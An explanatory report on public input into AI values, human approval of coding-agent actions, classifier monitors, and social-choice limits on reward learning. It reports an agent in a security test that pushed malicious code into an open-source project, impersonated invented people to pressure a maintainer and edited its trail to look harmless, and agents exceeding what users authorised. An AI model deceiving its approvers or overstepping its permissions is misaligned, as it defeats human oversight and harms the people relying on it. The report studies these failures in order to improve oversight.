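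But even with a bigger sample, a developer still has to decide what to do when countries disagree, and combining their answers creates other problems. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a country building its own model should mark each provision in the model's constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, and keep revising the document. People could then see where they still disagreed. Suppose a country can't agree whether a chatbot should help a fifteen-year-old girl get contraception without telling her parents. Marking the rule "contested" is more honest than inventing a consensus, but developers still have to decide how the chatbot should respond when she asks.

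Others doubt that any process can settle a system's values in advance. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, argue that people often discover what they care about only when a system does something that feels wrong. They asked 12 people who used language models for research to record such moments in a diary and then discuss them in workshops. The participants mostly described unexpected answers, failures at a task or awkward social behaviour, rather than violations of broad ethical principles. Some wanted controls for adjusting the model, and some wanted to be free not to use it at all. Twelve people from the researchers' own academic networks are too small and narrow a sample to show how common this is, but many people will recognise the experience. It is a good reason to let users adjust a model within public rules, but a weaker reason to do without the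 rules, because a user who wants to harass his former wife shouldn't decide which values apply.

### A citizens' council

In June 2026, Frazier proposed a "People's AI Constitution Council," a public body with some power over developers. Its members would be 100 randomly selected Americans who together represent the country. They would spend three months learning about AI and then serve for two years.

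The council would choose three model constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check the candidates for gaps and dangers, and later test how models trained on each one performed. If AI changed so much that a constitution no longer worked, the centre could call the council back to amend it. A company that wanted federal contracts requiring these standards would have to train its models on one of the three.

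This would bind developers more tightly than OpenAI's survey did, and the regular tests would address the gap between a constitution and a model's behavior. The two-year terms would also let people correct their predecessors' mistakes, which none of the trials allowed.

The framing problem would remain, because experts from government and industry would prepare the training materials and the companies might well submit the most polished drafts. If the council had to choose among three versions of what the companies already wanted, it would be much like a supervisor who can only approve. Frazier's signature route provides some protection, as long as outside groups can write a constitution good enough to compete.

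The council's power would also depend on how much companies valued federal contracts. Frazier thinks few companies would give them up, and he expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the same standard. If he is right, the council's choices would affect users well beyond the government, probably including people in other countries who had no chance of being selected for the council.

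## Whether a person in the loop really decides

A public constitution can set an AI agent's aims, but someone still has to stop the agent when it goes wrong. That supervisor really decides only if they would answer a bad proposal differently from a good one. The best recent evidence on whether supervisors do this comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer.

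### Approving commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

These figures prove less than they seem to. Imagine that ten of every 10,000 commands are dangerous. A careful user might refuse all ten, along with 290 safe commands that she thinks are a waste of time. A careless user might refuse 300 safe commands and let all ten dangerous ones through. Both have an approval rate of 97%. In general, if a share p of commands is dangerous, and a user refuses a share d of the dangerous ones and a share f of the safe ones, then:

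approval rate = 1 − pd − (1 − p)f

If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous command will have an approval rate only a tenth of a percentage point lower than a user who catches none. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

Anthropic ran an experiment to measure d, the number that matters. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

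Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, which replaces the human approver with a classifier, an AI model that judges whether each action is safe. The classifier blocked 937 commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that people had approved. It let through six that people had blocked. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

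The testers also got worse over a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People who get through that many prompts may click faster to begin with, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because an agent that doesn't stop to ask can do more work. It says business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. The experiment may also have understated how vigilant people are, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half of them.

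The classifier may look better than it is, because clearly dangerous commands are presumably the easiest to recognise. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would never miss a dangerous command. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, attacked a later version with synthetic examples. The miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

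Anthropic also looked at sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users mostly choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

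In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Claude Code now goes back to asking about each action only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Most users have therefore moved from being in the loop to being on it at best. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories from Anthropic, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding that it had worked until 5 a.m., which means nobody was watching it for most of that time.

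### Why people stop checking

Automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's wrong suggestions or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. They don't have to be lazy to make either mistake. If a proper check takes 20 seconds and one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user has to spend about five and a half hours checking for each danger she finds. If the agent improves and only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, that rises to about 56 hours. A more reliable agent therefore gives its supervisor less reason to pay attention and less practice at spotting mistakes.

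*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times, and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. Developers who use agents are usually busy with something else, since they hand over tasks to free themselves for other work.

Many users switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions automatically, and some accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds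 of prompts per session.

In 31 cases the approval prompt lacked information the user needed. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products ask for approval with no context, while others show the raw command, which programmers can often judge but most other people can't. A retired teacher who uses an agent to sort her photographs could read every prompt carefully and still not know what she was agreeing to.

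Even conscientious experts may check an AI agent's output carefully but not its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because an agent can delete a file or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. The developers were not a representative sample, and they reported their own habits, so they may have overstated how careful they were.

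*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people as they oversaw AI agents. When their oversight failed, they had still run tests and inspected the results, but not in a way that would have exposed the hidden defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. An accountant might make the same mistake with an agent's payroll spreadsheet by confirming that every column added up but never checking the overtime rate. The participants were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. A supervisor's feeling that she has checked enough is therefore a poor guide to whether she has.

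Neither adding more prompts nor waiting to review the finished work would solve this problem. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that developers can't test for every failure in advance because agents can combine actions in too many ways. They conclude that people need to supervise agents while they run. This is reasonable, but the most common way to do it is the permission prompt, and answering prompts wears down the attention people need to supervise well.

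### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. This is evidence against defending human approval on grounds of complementarity, the idea that even a weak approver could improve the combined result. The combination also did worse on decision tasks than on tasks that involved creating something.

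Suppose, for example, that a doctor makes the right diagnosis 70% of the time and an AI system 90% of the time. If she follows her own judgement in a fifth of cases, but is no better than chance at picking the ones where the system is wrong, the pair will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of the time. That is much better than her own 70%, but worse than the 90% she would get by never overruling the system. To improve on the system, she has to know when it is wrong, which Anthropic's testers mostly did not know.

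The experiments in the meta-analysis predate the wide use of AI agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites a more recent and more hopeful result from Shao and colleagues, who found that agents performed better when they collaborated with a person. Simulated users also did better when collaborating, though communication problems meant that their tasks took more steps. A collaborator can contribute more than an approver. If an agent is planning a family's holiday, the mother can tell it that her son gets carsick, which it couldn't learn from a timetable. If she is only asked to approve the finished booking, she may not think to mention it.

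It is uncertain how far these results apply outside the laboratory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most work on overseeing AI for either using controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks or being largely conceptual. A judge who may have to defend her ruling on appeal has more reason to be careful than a tester working on an imaginary project. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that people can approve dangerous actions without noticing, but it isn't an estimate of how often judges do so.

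### When people do refuse

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to carry out individual actions. A plan comes up once in a task instead of dozens of times, and it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Most importantly, it concerns what the user wants, which she knows about.

The 39% has the same weakness as the 97%, because a rejection rate doesn't show whether people rejected the right plans. Some users may have rejected good plans because they wanted a different approach. But this matters less for plans, since a user who turns down a sound plan because she wants a simpler website isn't making a mistake. She is telling the agent her preferences, which is much of the reason for involving her.

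People may be especially useful here because it is hard for a machine to work out what a user has agreed to. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Someone who asks an agent to clear out old versions of her code may mean the ones on her laptop, not the ones her colleagues share. She knows which she meant, but the classifier has to infer it from what she typed.

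Approving a plan can't replace checking the actions taken to carry it out. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The user who requested the upload would have had no reason to object to the original plan. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. This division of labour makes sense because its classifier checked for a rare danger and the user decided what she wanted.

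Human judgement also stopped a much more serious attempt in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge. It had given them internet access and switched off some of the safeguards that normally block such behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer still refused to accept the code.

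This is a striking success for human review, and in some ways a harder test than Anthropic's experiment, because the agent was actively trying to deceive the approver. But an open-source maintainer has advantages the testers lacked. Maintainers already have reason to view strangers' proposals with some suspicion, and they can usually read the code, think about it for a few days and say no without anyone's permission. The project is also their own, so they have a stake in protecting it.

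However, this single case doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such an attempt. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Its own staff were not watching the agents live. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July because general security monitoring automatically flagged unusual data leaving the system. They then responded well, shutting down all the runs within an hour.

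The incident also shows that when an agent needs only a person's approval to reach its goal, deceiving that person becomes a way to get it. Nobody had told the agent to lie. AISI thinks the agent did so because it kept looking for ways to complete its task.

### What an approver needs

Suppose a clerk checks an AI system's decisions about widows' pensions, and the system proposes to stop Mrs Hall's payments because she has remarried. If the clerk sees only the system's summary, it will make sense to her and she will approve it. But the marriage record belongs to another woman with the same name, and the clerk can discover this only with information from outside the system, such as the original certificate or a phone call to Mrs Hall.

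Anthropic's engineers took a similar precaution with their classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these might sway it toward a bad decision. When the engineers included the explanations and the results of the agent's earlier actions, the classifier was worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorised. Human approvers usually see the machine's explanation, and the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study relied too much on such explanations.

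Colleagues are another independent source of information. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, and between them and its developers and the people it affects. She worries that AI will discourage professionals from asking one another for advice, because it sounds certain and tends to agree with them. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

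If the clerk finds the mistake, she also needs the authority to act on it. An override button is not enough if her manager counts every override against her, or if she needs two signatures to keep a pension going and none to stop it.

Aclerk also needs enough time to review each case. If she has to clear 300 cases in a working day of seven and a half hours, she has 90 seconds for each, which is too short for a phone call. If the office sends her only 20, she has more than 22 minutes for each, but someone has to choose those 20. If the system refers only the cases in which its confidence is low, she will never see Mrs Hall's, because the system got it wrong with high confidence. The office could also send her some cases chosen at random and every case in which a mistake would do severe harm.

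Some engineers in Vorwerck's customer stories already reserve their attention for high-stakes actions. One at the software company Gusto lets auto mode handle most of his work but checks each action himself when an agent is changing live systems. He says he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. Anthropic is enthusiastic about auto mode, but it also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

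Designers can reduce the number of cases further by making mistakes less harmful. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. If the pension office could restore a payment the same afternoon, with compensation, the clerk could safely review more decisions after they took effect. This wouldn't work for an agent that sends emails, because an email can't be taken back once the recipient has read it.

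An office that wants to know whether its clerks are really deciding can plant known mistakes among their cases and count how many they catch. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff check. Planted mistakes also help keep people alert by giving them something to find more often. If the clerks caught only 14% of the planted mistakes, the office should not tell widows that a person decided their cases.

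### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to ask for more than a person's presence. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop*, the article requires, among other things, that overseers be aware of the system's limitations and of automation bias and, where appropriate, be able to disregard, override or stop the system's output.

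Awareness may not help as much as legislators hope. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Their knowledge clearly didn't make them careful, but it probably didn't cause the lax review, since people who use agents heavily are likely both to hear about more incidents and to click through more prompts.

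The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report on AI on 14 September 2026. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee said that a human in the loop should not be enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the AI's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, says reviewers also need permission to act on their judgement and the practical power to do so in the time available.

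In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights also objects that UK law leaves most of the responsibility with the organisations that use AI rather than those that design it. This directly affects oversight. For example, a pension office can give its clerks more time, but only the designer can change software that hides the original marriage certificate.

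The committee's proposals are not law, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moves in the opposite direction. It allows organisations to make decisions with no human involvement in more circumstances than before, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026). The data regulator has consulted on guidance that would ask employers to think harder about how much people are involved. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the government's deadline for replying to the committee has passed without any commitments.

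A legal requirement for oversight can even do harm if nobody checks that the oversight works. Crick discusses Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that these policies often expect people to do things that evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and that this may falsely reassure the public about a flawed system. A minister who might have hesitated to let software stop people's pensions could feel comfortable doing so if a clerk had to approve each case.

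Crick also points out that it matters whether people other than the approver are involved. Mrs Hall knows better than any clerk whether she has remarried, and she has far more reason to notice the mistake, provided the office tells her why her payments have stopped.

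## How stable people's answers are and what is lost when they are combined

When asked the same question again a few days later, people are less consistent about what is important to them than about facts such as whether they have remarried. Every design that takes an AI system's values from people depends on these less consistent answers, and most such designs then have to combine many people's answers into one.

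### Asking the same person twice

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how consistently people chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the details in a different order so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

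In the larger of the two studies, the researchers analysed answers from 52 people. On questions where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three questions that divided the group, they did so only 86–88% of the time, and only five people gave the same answer every time on all six questions. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time would contradict herself about 24% of the time if asked the same question twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

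Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers varied. On the divisive questions, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one question. They also wavered most when their own standards, which the researchers estimated from their choices, gave the two patients nearly equal claims.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study in which the 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers about 6–20% of the time. More than 1,400 people had started, and those who dropped out or failed the attention checks may well have been less consistent, so the rate for the general public could be higher.

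Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have been working out their views by answering the questions, which psychologists call preference construction. An AI system should probably follow the earlier answers if people were tired and the later ones if they were learning, but the choices alone don't show which was happening. In the least stable group of 153 people, the weight they gave each fact shifted a lot between sessions. Models trained on each person's answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the most stable one.

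The wording of a question can also affect the answer, which is called a framing effect. A patient may agree to an operation when the surgeon says that 90 in 100 people survive it, but hesitate when told that 10 in 100 die. A survey that uses only one wording for each question can't detect this.

### Agreement between raters

Developers who train models on human ratings have the same problem. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people compared pairs of AI answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was only slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 comparisons, which is not clearly better than chance. The researchers therefore tested their models only on strong preferences. This makes the test more reliable but leaves out the cases where people have no firm preference.

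Raters may disagree with each other even if each is consistent. When people compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two raters gave exactly the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they took opposite sides in just 10% of cases. When they differed, one of them had usually called the comparison a tie.

Other studies found much more consistency. Nine people rated 300 AI responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and the average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.967, where 1 would be perfect. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and when they saw a pair again, their rating never changed by more than one point. Anyone can compare two texts on a screen, whereas judging how promising a research idea is depends partly on opinion. A developer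 therefore needs to measure consistency for the particular question it is asking, though raters who all agree could still share the same mistake.

### Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

Suppose a woman is asked which of two patients should get a kidney. On Monday she chooses a father of two, and on Thursday she chooses the other patient, who has waited longer. She may have made a mistake on either day, or changed her mind in between. Watching her make more choices won't necessarily show which, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain why formally in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

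They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value to her of each thing she might do, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and lapses. If π is her behaviour, then:

p(R) = π

An observer can see a person's behavior (π) but not what she wants (R) or how she turns wants into actions (p). At least three explanations predict exactly the same taps from the nurse who keeps tapping on video clips at midnight. She may want the clips and be good at getting what she wants. She may not care about them and tap out of habit. Or she may hate them and be so irrational that she always does the opposite of what she wants.

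Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the last explanation, though absurd, can't be ruled out by preferring simpler ones, as scientists usually do. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the nurse's wishes and her way of pursuing them turns a sensible explanation into its opposite, but adds almost nothing to the program. The explanation that she wants exactly what she does is probably simpler than the truth, which has to include her tiredness and her weakness for short videos. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is the shortest.

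The nurse's sister could still tell that the nurse wants to go to bed. People share assumptions about what tiredness and temptation look like. Armstrong and Mindermann think an AI system would need similar assumptions, which it can't get from observation alone. Asking the nurse for her reasons would help only if the system assumed that she understood her own motives and reported them honestly.

This is also a problem for the proposal to predict the hospital ethics committee's decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann's imaginary observer can predict everything a person will do but can't separate her aims from her errors. An AI could likewise predict every verdict correctly and still not know what the members would decide if they stopped making mistakes. It would need to know that to follow their idealised values.

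### What larger groups can and can't fix

Asking more people can remove some errors. LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026), the university's account of research by Christian List and Franz Dietrich, gives the classic example of a contest to guess an ox's weight. Nearly 800 people entered and their guesses varied widely, but the middle guess was surprisingly close to the true weight.

Condorcet's jury theorem explains how this can happen when a group chooses between two answers. Suppose eleven judges each have a 0.6 chance of being right, and their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance that at least six are right is:

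Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from eleven. The majority does better than any single judge, and its advantage grows with the size of the group. If each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, the effect reverses.

| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 75% | 98% |
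| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 2% |

Part of the wavering in the kidney studies is error that larger groups can remove. If 70% of a large group usually favour one patient, and everyone gives their less usual answer 14% of the time, about 64% will favour that patient on any one day. The majority still favours the right patient, but it looks smaller than it is. This can matter when a procedure uses a cut-off. In the Anthropic trial, the product of a statement's levels of support in the two groups had to reach 0.723. A statement that 90% of each group really supported should score 0.81, but if people gave the wrong answer one time in ten, it would score only 0.67 and miss the cut-off.

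Larger groups can't remove errors that people share. *Independence and Interdependence* (List and Vermeule, 2014) gives the example of jurors who all depend on the evidence presented in court. Suppose this evidence points to the wrong verdict in 20% of cases, and each juror reads it correctly 75% of the time. One juror would be right 65% of the time and a majority vote of eleven jurors 78%, but even a million jurors could not do better than 80%. The size of the majority wouldn't help anyone detect misleading evidence, because about three-quarters of a very large jury would agree either way.

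Influence between jurors does less harm if each juror also has some information of her own. The jury might then behave like a smaller independent one, and adding jurors would make up for the difference. The danger is greater when people mistake copying for independent support. A few early votes for an option can then persuade others, whose votes persuade still more people. List and Vermeule point out that honeybees limit this problem. A scout is more likely to visit a site that others are dancing for, but she inspects it herself before she dances for it.

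"Right" is harder to define for values. The theorem may help villagers who disagree about the cost of a roof. But if they disagree about whether to spend the money on a bench or a ramp, there may be no correct answer for the majority to find, though some ways of choosing may be fairer than others.

Someone who believes that moral questions have true answers could still apply the theorem to them, but she would need a reason to think that people get these questions right more often than not. The villagers who wanted to keep a family out of the cottage got theirs wrong, and a larger meeting of people with the same prejudice would have been even more likely to refuse the family. We also can't assume that people would do better than chance on the unfamiliar moral questions that worry Wei Dai.

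### Three ways to count votes

When people choose among more than two options, the result can depend on how their choices are counted. Suppose a company asks 100 people how a chatbot should respond when someone asks whether assisted dying is wrong.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Refuse to answer | Give an overview | State an opinion |
| 35 | State an opinion | Give an overview | Refuse to answer |
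| 25 | Give an overview | State an opinion | Refuse to answer |

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so refusing wins with 40 votes, even though 60 people like it least. A Borda count gives points for each place in a ranking, here two for first, one for second and none for third. The overview wins with 125 points, ahead of 95 for an opinion and 80 for refusing. Pairwise voting, which Condorcet favoured, compares two options at a time. The overview beats refusing by 60 to 40 and an opinion by 65 to 35, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one in pairwise votes.

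Borda and Condorcet agree in this case but not always. In the earlier example of fifty villagers, thirty slightly prefer a bench while twenty badly need a wheelchair ramp. Someone now suggests a statue. The thirty rank the bench first, the ramp second and the statue last. The twenty rank the ramp first, the statue second and the bench last. The bench beats both alternatives by 30 to 20, so it is the Condorcet winner. But the Borda count gives 70 points to the ramp, 60 to the bench and 20 to the statue. Without the statue, the bench wins under both methods.

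Condorcet objected that Borda's method "relies on irrelevant factors", since how people feel about a statue shouldn't decide between a bench and a ramp. Borda's defenders can answer that the statue provides some information, because the twenty ranked the bench below even the statue, which suggests that they really don't want the bench.

Most people seem to favour compromise over majority rule when they choose for a group. In an experiment in Ambuehl and Bernheim's *Interpreting the Will of the People* (2021), participants saw how five other people ranked some options and then made a choice for them, such as who would do which task. More than 60% of participants favoured compromise even more strongly than the Borda count does, and few followed the majority. They also seemed to use low-ranked options to judge how strongly people felt. When the researchers removed an option that a participant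 had not chosen, the participant often switched to another of the remaining options. Participants had nothing to gain from these choices, so people who have to live with the result might choose differently.

Pairwise voting can also fail to produce a winner. Three siblings are deciding how to look after their father.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Care home | Live-in carer | Moving in with family |
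| Ben | Live-in carer | Moving in with family | Care home |
| Carol | Moving in with family | Care home | Live-in carer |

The care home beats the carer by two votes to one, the carer beats moving in, and moving in beats the care home. Each sibling's preferences are consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. If the siblings vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can decide what happens to their father.

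*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a proof that at least one such cycle becomes almost certain as the number of people rating AI outputs grows. The proof allows for very varied preferences, but real people's preferences are often more orderly. A cycle among poor answers also does no harm if one good answer beats them all.

### Why no voting rule is perfect

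Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that these problems have no general cure. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of at least three options into a group ranking. Suppose at least two people vote, they may rank the options in any order, and the group's ranking must contain no cycles. Then no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone ranks A above B, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
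- No single person's ranking always becomes the group's, whatever the others want.

Borda's method breaks the second condition, as the statue showed. Pairwise voting meets all three, but it can produce cycles.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers any rule that uses people's rankings to choose a single winner without relying on chance, where at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. Under such a rule, unless one person always gets their way, someone will sometimes do better by misreporting their ranking. For example, the thirty villagers could pretend to prefer the statue to the ramp. The Borda count would then give the bench 60 points, the statue 50 and the ramp 40, so the bench, their first choice, would win.

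Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings, so one way to avoid it is to use scores. If the thirty give the bench six out of ten and the ramp five, while the twenty give them two and ten, the ramp wins by 350 points to 220, whatever anyone thinks of the statue. But scoring assumes that ten out of ten means the same to everyone, and it doesn't prevent dishonesty. If the thirty claimed that the bench was worth ten to them and the ramp nothing, the bench would win by 340 to 200.

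Another solution works when people's preferences follow a simple pattern. Suppose five people are choosing how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite. If their favourites are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, the group can choose the median, 5, which beats any other setting in a pairwise vote. The person who wants 9 gains nothing by claiming to want 10. If the group used the average instead, the same lie would raise the result. The median performed comparatively well in List and Dietrich's study, according to LMU's account, but many moral questions don't fit on a single scale.

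Combining judgements on connected questions creates a further difficulty, called the discursive dilemma. Suppose Mrs Hall asks a tribunal of three judges for compensation. The judges agree that she should get it only if the pension office had a duty to check the marriage certificate and its failure to do so caused her loss.

| | Was there a duty? | Did the failure cause the loss? | Should she get compensation? |
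|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. The tribunal could vote only on the first two questions and award compensation because both answers are yes. Judge 2 could then get the result he thinks is right by voting that there was no duty, even though he believes there was. According to LMU, a group deciding complex, connected questions often can't fully achieve consistency, accuracy and resistance to manipulation all at once.

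The same difficulty could arise when members of the public vote separately on each rule for a chatbot. A majority might support each rule even though most voters would reject the full set, which is a good reason to hold a final vote on the complete document.

These theorems don't apply directly to every kind of AI training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can give an enormous range of answers and changes as it learns. The paper treats Arrow's result as a warning that no method will have every desirable property, rather than as a proof about language models.

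### Training on ratings as a kind of voting

Developers who train a model on many people's ratings are already using a rule for combining them, even if they never chose one. The reward model learns from raters' comparisons to give each answer y a score r(y), usually by fitting a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The formula treats disagreement as random variation around one shared scale. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters really want different things and the model has no information about who they are, the scores rank the answers exactly as a Borda count would.

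The reason is fairly simple. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer y satisfies:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

The right-hand side is how often people prefer y to another answer, which is y's Borda count on a scale from 0 to 1. The left-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

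If a developer trained a reward model on the fifty villagers' comparisons, the best-fitting scores would be about 0.31 for the ramp, 0 for the bench and −1.24 for the statue. The reward model would predict that 58% of villagers prefer the ramp to the bench, but 60% prefer the bench. Collecting more ratings from the same villagers would not correct this, because the error comes from fitting all their views to a single scale.

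Further training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for an ideally trained model, in which an answer's probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e raised to the power βr(y). Here r(y) is the answer's score, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If β is 10 and the model was originally as likely to suggest the bench as the ramp, it will now suggest the ramp about 21 times as often as the bench.

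Halpern and colleagues also point out that many developers first reduce the ratings for each pair to a single majority verdict. This step replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. The bench wins two contests and the ramp only one, so the same villagers would produce a model that recommends the bench. How developers collect the ratings can matter too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports another proof that reward training respects majorities if a single person labels each comparison.

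The Borda count doesn't always help a minority as it did in the village. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government award for students from low-income families. With only two possible answers, one that mentions the grant and one that doesn't, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, and the chatbot learns not to mention it. Yet if mentioning the grant makes the 20% of users who need it 50 points better off and everyone else one point worse off, users gain 9.2 points on average. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites several other papers in which training of this kind gives minority groups too little weight.

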